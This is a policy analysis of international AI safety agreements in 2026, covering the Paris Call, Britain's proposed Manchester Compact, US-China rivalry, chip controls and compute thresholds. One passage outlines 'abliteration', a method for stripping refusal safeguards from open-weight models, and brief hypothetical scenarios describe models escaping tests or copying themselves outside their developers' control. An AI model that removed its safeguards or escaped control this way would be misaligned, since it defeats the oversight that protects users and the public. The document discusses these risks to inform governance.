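Governments promise less than companies do. The only commitment that governments alone make is to provide whistleblower channels. On liability, they recognize that the law should "clarify" responsibility, partly to give companies legal certainty. A government could satisfy that wording either by making developers pay for the damage they cause or by capping what they owe. A cap would be close to the liability shield that the Future of Life Institute warned against in September.

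### Comparable tests and published results

The first part addresses a real problem with comparing test results. Suppose two companies each report that their model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks. One company turned the safeguards off and gave its model a hundred attempts at each task, while the other left the safeguards on and allowed a single attempt. The second model is probably much more dangerous, but nobody could tell this from the percentages.

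A standard format could make each company state how it ran the test, but it would not make them all run the same test. The common framework is meant to do that. The signatories set no deadline for it, so nobody will be able to show that they are late, whereas METR could show that Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline.

The international network of government testing institutes, which Britain coordinates, is the obvious body to design common tests, but the signatories only "recognize the role" that such networks can play. The United States is a founding member, so American officials could help write the tests without their government signing anything.

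The promise to publish also depends on what counts as sensitive. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on how a model helped to design a pathogen would be dangerous. But companies may want to withhold more than that. In the same month, METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on the company's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The MP Liam Byrne raised these redactions with the British prime minister, in an exchange he published as a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Anthropic's reason may be a good one, given that its worry is about the speed of the race. But the company signed the Paris Call four days after METR published the redacted assessment, and nothing in the declaration would have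 required it to release more.

The two commitments on outside evaluation differ in strength. All the signatories commit, without qualification, to follow official safety standards "with credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A few lines later, the developers promise to support independent evaluators only where this is appropriate and consistent with what they already do. A company that wants to turn an evaluator away will cite the second commitment. A government could cite the first in reply, but only once its authorities have set or recognized a standard.

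### Means to shut a model down

Developers commit to installing "fail-safe mechanisms" for shutting down operations "within their control", even when a model is still in training or used only by the company's own staff. The commitment therefore covers models like the internal one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. If a model attacks other people's systems while running on its developer's computers, a shutdown mechanism would stop it, provided the model cannot disable the mechanism and somebody notices the attack in time.

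The promise has two weaknesses. First, companies must have the mechanism, but the signatories did not say when companies must use it. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had agreed to give up a model altogether if they could not bring an extreme risk down. Second, the Paris text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a company could argue that limiting what a model may do is enough.

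The other weakness is the phrase "within their control". It was probably unavoidable, because a company cannot switch off a computer that belongs to someone else. But it leaves out some of the worst cases: a stolen model, a model that has copied itself to outside machines, and every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Mistral and Black Forest Labs both release open-weight models, and the promise covers only the copies they run themselves.

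The developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of removing a model's safeguards. Someone with an open-weight model compares its internal activity when it refuses harmful requests with its activity when it answers harmless ones, finds the pattern most closely linked to refusing, and edits the model's parameters to suppress it. This takes far less computing power than training a model, and the edited model will usually answer requests that the original refused. No earlier frontier declaration seems to have named the technique. But the signatories only acknowledge that it is important to address the risk "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". Stronger wording would have been difficult because the signatories include Mistral and Hugging Face, which depend on open models, and Anthropic, which sells only closed ones.

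### Warnings and whistleblowers

The third part of the Paris Call improves in one respect on the Call for Control, which asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. The Paris Call also mentions "material precursor signals of serious harm", meaning early signs that something could go badly wrong. A model that escapes its test environment without causing damage would count. The Paris Call covers sharing such information between companies and governments, between governments, and between companies. Sharing between companies would help most when several of them have the same weakness, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer.

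However, the signatories only recognize the value of these measures. The heading of the third part mentions commitment to information sharing and early warning, and the signatories call rapid alert systems "essential", but no company has to report any particular incident. A company that concealed an escape would go against the text's intent without breaking a specific promise.

The whistleblower channels could partly make up for this, because employees can report what a company would rather not disclose. The promise is also easy to check, since anyone can see in a year whether each of the nine countries has a secure channel for concerns about AI. Finland, France and the Netherlands may need to add little, because EU law already protects people who report breaches of many EU rules.

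Protecting whistleblowers is harder than giving them a reporting channel. Retaliation comes from the employer, as dismissal or a lawsuit, so a government can prevent it only through its own employment law and courts. Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco could warn the British or Canadian government, but neither could save the engineer's job. Developers do no more than recognize the importance of reporting lines that "protect internal researchers".

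### The complaint that it lacks teeth

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks teeth, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. One such limit would be "no company releases a model that gives a novice significant help in making a pathogen". So far companies have written such rules only for themselves. In Seoul in 2024, ministers had hoped to work on common thresholds. Two and a half years later, the signatories of the Paris Call, who included many of the leading companies and four G7 governments, did not attempt to set any.

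The other promises achieve less without a limit on how dangerous a released model may be. Companies can evaluate a model in a common format, publish the result and warn each other about it, then release the model anyway. The Paris Call leaves each developer to decide how much danger is too much, unless a national authority takes over that decision.

Macron, however, wrote on X that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on independent and public evaluation, on sharing alerts and on making developers responsible. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* also reported that the participants had agreed on these points. This overstates the outcome, because Bessent took part and the United States signed nothing. Macron also wrote that everyone's commitment would guarantee safety, but CeSIA essentially objects that commitments guarantee very little without limits or penalties.

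Even so, the text has a reasonable defence, which is that common tests have to come before limits. Experts still disagree about how to measure the abilities that a limit would refer to, and if nobody can measure them, companies can simply declare that they are below the limit. The argument would be stronger if the signatories had set a date for the tests or said that limits would follow.

### Britain's four aims

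Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had promised the UN General Assembly in September to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He offered Britain as "an honest broker" (*Burnham*, a news item in the Norwegian Teknisk Ukeblad), saying it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU, and worked with China, India and Brazil. But he also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in the same speech (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*), which made the offer harder for China to accept.

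On 30 November Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact" before a committee of senior MPs. He read out a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute stressed its uncertainty but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham added that Britain's cyber security centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

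*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" that the Prime Minister wants countries to agree on. Three of them closely match promises that Britain had just signed in Paris.

| Aim of the Manchester Compact | Closest passage in the Paris Call | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Developers have the means to shut models down | People must also be able to detect the fault |
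| Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly | Developers disclose known risks; signatories see value in sharing incidents | Developers would be expected to report incidents |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Developers support evaluation "where appropriate" | No qualifier so far |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Developers acknowledge the risk of removed safeguards | Possibly limits on who can obtain a model |

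The comparison flatters the Compact. Britain has written an opening proposal, and qualifiers usually arrive during negotiations.

Burnham went further in front of the MPs than his office did in writing. He said the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript Byrne published. This resembles the access Amodei offered outside evaluators in September, and an expert inside a lab can see problems during training that someone given only the finished model would miss. Burnham also wanted developers to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". He may have meant restricting open-weight models, which would conflict with China's policy of promoting them and with the business of several French and American companies. If he meant only that developers should screen their customers, most governments could accept it.

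The four aims also would not limit recursive self-improvement with little or no human involvement, which was the main danger Burnham warned about. A company could automate all its research and still satisfy the aims, as long as it reported the risks, gave the experts access and kept the ability to intervene. Volker Türk had asked for such a limit in September, and Amodei had asked for one for the longer term.

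Britain brings resources that Norway and Finland could not. Burnham offered other countries the AI Security Institute's help. This matters to a government such as Sierra Leone's, which signed the Paris Call but has no comparable staff. The latest British budget adds £500 million, but that money has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing.

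### Why the G20

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Eighteen of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments have their headquarters in one of those countries, and the other two are in the United Arab Emirates. The Paris Call's signatories could apply its promises at home to only a few developers, whereas a rule adopted by every G20 member would cover nearly all of these companies, including the Chinese ones.

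India has none of the leading AI companies, but it matters because it has an enormous number of users and a strong voice among developing countries. It already accepted detailed wording on dangerous abilities in Seoul. India's support would make it harder for other governments to dismiss the Compact as a project of rich countries.

Only eight of the 19 countries have signed the Call for Control at its launch, the Paris Call or both: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa and Türkiye. The other eleven include the United States, China, India and Russia. Brazil, Indonesia and Russia are founding members of China's new AI organization in Shanghai, though Kazakhstan, also a member, still signed the Call for Control.

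### How consensus could thin the text

The G20 has no charter and does not vote. The country chairing it circulates a draft, officials mark the wording they cannot accept, and the chair looks for a version nobody objects to. Any member can therefore weaken a sentence by refusing to accept it, and the others have to decide whether keeping the sentence is worth a public failure to agree.

Negotiation could weaken the third aim, that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The following objections are invented, but they fit what the governments have said elsewhere. The United States might refuse anything that looks like international control and ask to add "as determined by national authorities". China might ask for "with full respect for sovereignty", and India might want the word "voluntary", as in its own summit declaration. Each request is modest, but together they would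 reduce the aim to saying that countries may invite experts to check companies if they wish, which they can already do.

Past agreements suggest the minimum that G20 members are likely to accept. In 2019 the G20 leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, welcomed non-binding AI principles taken from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Under these principles, AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their life, and those who build or run them should put in safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". The G20 has therefore already accepted the core of Burnham's first aim in general terms, and a Manchester text that only repeated that people must stay in control would add little. Its value would lie in details such as who checks a model and how fast a company must report an incident, but members are most likely to strike these out.

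As chair, Britain could also settle for strong wording that most members support, even if the United States does not. At the Hamburg summit in 2017, the leaders noted that the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement, and the others declared the agreement irreversible. In 2025 the Johannesburg summit issued a declaration even though the United States stayed away and objected. On climate, the other countries could still cut their own emissions, but a frontier AI text without the United States would miss most of the leading developers, as the Paris Call did, even with more countries signing.

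Burnham has tried to make agreement easier for Washington. He called the four aims "guardrails" and told the MPs that this was President Trump's word. But the American government had already rejected new global governance structures, and Stan describes Burnham's G20 plan as a push for global rules that Trump rejects. The aims include no new institution, which removes one American objection. They still require outsiders to check companies, whereas the White House Accord left such checks to auditors whom the companies can choose.

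### What Britain has not settled

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. The details should show whether "independent experts can check" means giving experts a few days with a finished model or continuous access during training. Standards written by testers are also harder to weaken than a leaders' statement, because officials who want to change a test have to explain what is technically wrong with it.

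G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). This leaves about a year, which is a short time to negotiate an international agreement but a long time in AI development. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the tight timetable among the obstacles. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which means a smaller group that goes ahead without the rest rather than a G20 consensus. Britain may eventually have to choose between the two.

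Burnham's announcement also leaves the Compact's legal form open. It could be a few paragraphs in the leaders' declaration, a separate text that countries sign, or the start of negotiations on a treaty. He did not say whether companies would sign it, as they signed the Paris Call. If they do not, the promises on incident reporting and outside checks will depend on governments turning them into law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI bill. A government that opposed the Compact could reasonably ask why it should impose duties on its developers before Britain has done so.

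## Competition and agreements between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call, and the Manchester Compact will achieve little unless both accept it. Each has reason to fear that if it holds its own developers back, the other will take the lead. They reached a few small agreements in 2026, none of which limits what either country's companies may build. In September they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for incidents. In November, according to American officials, their presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" and on keeping people involved in military decisions.

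### A small model of the race

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The table shows how good each outcome is for each state, using invented scores where higher is better.

| What the states do | If racing alone pays | If racing alone is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

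When a state gains more from racing alone than from mutual restraint, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains a point by racing.

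Racing alone may be worth less than that, because an unsafe system can also harm the country that built it. If it is worth only 2, a country does best to show restraint when its rival does, which brings 3. It still does best to race if its rival races. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above 50%. At 60%, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6, while at 40%, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4.

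### What a declaration can change

In a stag hunt, a declaration can work without any penalty for breaking it. Suppose each government would race if it thought the other was 45% likely to restrain its developers, but would restrain its own if it thought the likelihood was 55%. A joint promise that raised both estimates from 45% to 55% would then change both decisions.

The same promise would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing remains the better choice unless the payoffs change. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing, such as sanctions or the loss of a large market, would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Declarations rarely bring penalties that large.

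Restraint depends on governments' beliefs about the danger as much as on their trust in each other. If racing alone is worth *T* to a government, and *T* is less than 3, restraint is better when the probability *p* that its rival also shows restraint is above 1/(4 − *T*). A government that puts *T* at 2.5 has to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back, but one that puts it at 1 needs to be only 33% sure. Good evidence that a country's own models could harm it may therefore encourage restraint more than another promise would. But each government must also believe that its rival understands the danger. If it thinks the rival sees a prisoner's dilemma, it will expect the rival to race and will race too.

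Promises of restraint are also hard to take at face value, because even a state that plans to race is better off if its rival holds back, getting 2 instead of 1. It therefore has a reason to promise restraint without meaning it. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection about games of this kind in 1990. A promise is more convincing if making it requires a sacrifice or if the other side can check it.

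### Objections to the model

In the model, each state chooses once, but real governments choose repeatedly. Suppose each state restrains its developers until the other races, and then races for good. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats would gain 1 point now and lose 2 in every later round, so cheating brings no net gain as long as each round counts at least a third as much as the one before. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT II in roughly this way. The strategy requires each side to notice cheating. It also fails if a government believes that the first country with self-improving AI will win permanently, because there would be no later round in which to punish that country.

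The United States is ahead of China in frontier AI, so a freeze would preserve its lead, which gives China a reason to refuse one. The United States can safely slow down a little only if it knows how far ahead it is.

Companies make many of the decisions that the model attributes to states. OpenAI's closest competitors are Anthropic and Google, and the three companies would keep competing even if every Chinese developer stopped. Rivalry with China is therefore only part of the reason American companies race, though it is a convenient argument against regulating them.

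Finally, restraint comes in degrees. Telling a rival about an accident gives away very little, while a cap on training could make a country lose its lead. One would expect rivals to agree first on subjects where they give up little, as the United States and China have done.

The model cannot show which game the two governments are in, because that depends on the numbers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has described winning against China as what counts most in AI. That sounds like the view of someone in a prisoner's dilemma.

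### How close the race is

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated this from benchmark scores. In October the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

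Both estimates cover only models that people outside the companies can use. The most capable American models may be internal, and Chinese developers may be holding models back too, so the real gap could be quite different from three months.

If the United States leads China by about three months, pausing alone for longer than that would let Chinese developers catch up, provided they kept their present pace. This makes Anthropic's reasons for weakening its promise to pause easier to understand, but it also strengthens the case for an agreement, because neither country can count on a long lead.

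The gap in computing power looks much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, though, and the gap between the countries' totals could be smaller if China has many medium-sized data centres.

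China's models are three months behind those of the United States, even though China has far less computing power, partly because a follower can learn from what the leader has already shown to be possible. Computing power may matter more from now on, because a developer that uses AI agents to do its research needs chips to run them. If so, the gap between the two countries' models could widen even if Chinese researchers are just as good.

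### American chip controls

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls do not rely on trust, because the United States does not need a promise of restraint from a rival that cannot keep up.

Washington has eased some of its controls as well as imposing them. By the time Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, it had relaxed those on Nvidia's H200 chip and deregulated trade in mid-range chips, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. China had suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November.

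On 16 November, three days before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips. They now also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Renting had been an obvious way for these companies to get around a ban on buying chips.

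Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China wanted to build its own supply. Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". But DeepSeek reported in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Both statements could be true, because answering users' questions is less demanding than training a frontier model.

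If the shortage of orders means that China would rather do without H200s than depend on them, an offer to sell more would give Washington little leverage in negotiations. The controls may also make Beijing less likely to believe that Washington would honour a promise of mutual restraint. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the new controls to test the improvement in relations after Shenzhen.

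Supporters of the controls can answer that a large lead would let the United States slow down without being overtaken. Bessent concluded instead that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, which would be a reason to keep racing.

### Distillation

A developer can also catch up by distillation, in which it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can cost much less than developing the same abilities independently.

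On 8 September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

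People disagree about how much it has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three had an interest in their answer or were close to people who did.

The answer affects the argument about restraint. If Washington is right, Chinese developers depend on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States would lose less by pausing than its officials fear. If Chinese developers owe most of their progress to their own research, the United States would lose more by pausing, but stopping distillation would also do less to protect its lead. American officials can't easily argue both that China mostly copies American work and that it would race ahead if the United States paused.

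### China's draft export controls

China has begun to protect its own AI technology too. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

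These exemptions fit China's promotion of open models in its proposals to other countries. They also limit how much the controls can improve safety, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. This should help Chinese officials see more clearly what their developers send abroad. They could use the information to stop a dangerous model or to keep a valuable one at home.

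### What the two governments agreed in Washington

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published lists of results afterwards. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the White House's wording.

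| Subject | White House | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the leaders agreed to use | "AI" throughout, with no agreement about the name |
| Dialogue | An exchange of views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |

The two versions are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. They differ mainly in the dialogue's name. Chinese officials kept writing "AI", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue has the same scope under either name.

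China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the presidents had also agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That would be a more substantial commitment than exchanging views, but it is missing from China's own list of eight.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon set limits, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Less than a week after the summit's AI talks, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. The administration apparently distinguishes talking to China about accidents from accepting common rules, though the public could easily miss the difference.

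### How the incident channel could help

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is useful because a hotline's main purpose is to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese engineers see an intrusion coming from an American data centre, but they cannot tell whether it is an accident or an American intelligence operation. An early call from Washington, with technical details that the engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

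But American officials can pass on a warning only if they know about the escape. The White House Accord does not require companies to report incidents to the government, so officials might first learn of the escape from their Chinese counterparts. Chinese officials would also have to believe that it was an accident, and they might not, because a government that had ordered an attack would give the same explanation.

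The governments have not published a definition of an incident either. In talks before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. That would cover an incident involving the power grid but perhaps not a similar escape that did no damage. Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The Chinese list mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". An AI incident could concern both channels, because soldiers would probably be among the first to suspect an attack. The two governments would benefit from deciding in advance which channel to use.

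The agreement is modest, but it fits the model well. Both countries gain from avoiding a war neither intends, and neither has to slow down. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make relations more stable than the leaders' friendship alone could.

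### What they agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The American and Chinese accounts overlap much less this time.

Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, neither country has anything to carry out. The phrase could mean a ban on helping terrorists make weapons, or only a label on AI-generated videos. Trump spoke out against strong AI regulation the same day.

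Bessent described a more specific agreement a day later. According to AsiaOne, the two presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first rule covers a drone choosing a single target, but the second may not.

The word "involved" is also weak, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer-generated list of targets is involved in the decision but has hardly made it.

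The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This was Xi's proposal, not a report of an agreement. One English version has "safety risks" where a longer version from Xinhua has "security risks", probably because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

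China may well have agreed to what Bessent described. Its ambassador told the Security Council in September that people should keep the final decision when armed forces use AI, a stronger statement than Bessent's. But until Beijing confirms the agreement, other countries have only an American official's television interview to rely on, and Chinese commanders have no public text to follow.

A clearer precedent came in November 2024, when, according to Nover in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers far more kinds of military action but requires only that people be involved, not that they make the decision. Neither agreement is known to include a way to check a rival's command systems.

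Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why the two countries could reach it. Neither president wants a machine to start a war, and each can keep a person in the chain of command without giving up a better model. That promise would be harder to keep if AI made decisions so much faster than people that an army with humans in its chain of command expected to lose.

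### Whether the dialogue has met

The two governments held at least one session of the dialogue before they announced it. On 20 September, a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and an American team led by Bessent held trade talks in New York and also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This explains why, a few days later, both governments referred to the "next" exchange.

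It is less clear whether the two countries kept the promise of another exchange in November. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said on 11 November that the countries had launched a new AI dialogue, but this does not show that officials had met again. There is no clear public account of a separate November session. The Korea Times had expected the promised exchange to be the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If it was, they kept the promise, but the meeting lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time for AI.

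A treasury secretary and a vice-premier responsible for trade are unusual leaders for talks on dangerous AI. Their authority and frequent meetings are an advantage. But if AI stays within the trade talks, either side could suspend the AI dialogue in a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths, or demand a concession for continuing it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen thought the governments might prefer to start with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chips.

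Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments would show more progress by setting a date for the next session, agreeing on what counts as an incident and naming the officials who will answer the other side's calls than by issuing another statement about human control.

### Whether a deal between the two must come first

One view is that a deal between the United States and China has to come before everything else. Fourteen of the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments are based in the two countries, as are DeepSeek and Alibaba. If either country races, restraint by Norway or Canada makes almost no difference. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests is a precedent for powerful states agreeing first. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves, and more than 100 countries later joined.

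The other view is that a coalition of other states can influence both the United States and China. Most of these states buy AI instead of building the most advanced models, and a large group of customers can set conditions. If the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada allowed the sale only of models that had passed the same independent tests, American and Chinese developers would both lose those markets if they skipped the tests. In the model of the race, this lowers the reward for racing for both countries at once, so neither has to trust the other.

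Under such a rule, developers could still race with models that they use only internally, armed forces could use models without a European sales licence, and people could still download open-weight models. Stan reports that Washington has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. No group of states has yet shown that it would risk American retaliation or the loss of the best models.

The first view is right about limiting how fast AI advances, because no coalition of customers can make either country slow down if it believes the other will not. But it would be a mistake to wait for a deal between them before doing anything else. Three presidential summits in 2026 produced a dialogue with one confirmed session, an incident channel with no published definition and a military promise that only one side has described in public. Several generations of models could appear before the two governments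 reach the harder subjects if AI keeps developing at its present speed.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests a way to combine the two views. In 1958 Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, began pressing at the United Nations for a treaty to stop their spread, and the General Assembly backed the idea unanimously in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union produced identical drafts in 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature a year later. Ireland could not have made the superpowers agree, but its efforts gave them a proposal to build on when they were ready.

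The states that signed the Call for Control and the Paris Call have already said that governments should share reports of serious incidents. They could similarly agree on what counts as serious and what a report should contain. The United States and China need such a definition for their own channel, and both may find it easier to adopt one from Singapore or Norway than from each other.

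## What an international oversight body would have to do

The Call for Control proposes an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Standards are the easiest to imagine, because international bodies already write them for other dangerous technologies. Thresholds are harder because regulators cannot measure a model's capabilities until it exists, although they can measure computing power before training starts. For verification, inspectors could begin counting chips and visiting data centres now, but the tools that would let rivals check each other without exposing secrets are years from wide use.

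### Common standards

A standard for frontier AI would specify which dangers to test for, how to run the tests and how to protect a model from theft. Civil aviation shows how such standards can work across borders. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by a 1944 treaty, adopts technical standards for aircraft and crews. National authorities certify the aircraft and crews, and other countries must accept those certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but governments can keep out airlines from a country with weak oversight.

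An international AI body could arrange for one national institute to test a model and for the others to accept the result. Developers might support this because they would not have to repeat similar tests in 20 countries.

The comparison with aviation has two weaknesses. An airline has to land in the countries it serves, but a company can use a model internally or publish it for anyone to download. Aviation regulators also know from decades of accidents which rules prevent crashes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors may be able to prove that a model scored below a limit on a test, but somebody still has to show that the limit reduces the risk.

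### A threshold based on computing power

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is roughly 6 times the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

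6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

The main advantage of compute is that a regulator can calculate it from the developer's plans, before the model exists. The training would take about four weeks on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed, so it would also need a large building and a lot of electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

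But compute is an imperfect proxy for ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match the example model a year later with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold.

Developers can also get around a threshold without waiting. They can train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one that stays under the limit. Or they can let a small model work for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a threat to the whole approach, though many of the techniques eventually stop giving better results. The paper suggests a lower limit, such as 10²⁴, for models given extra training to make better use of longer work.

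A lower limit, however, would cover too many models for governments to hold an emergency meeting about each one. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, according to Scher and colleagues.

### A threshold based on tests

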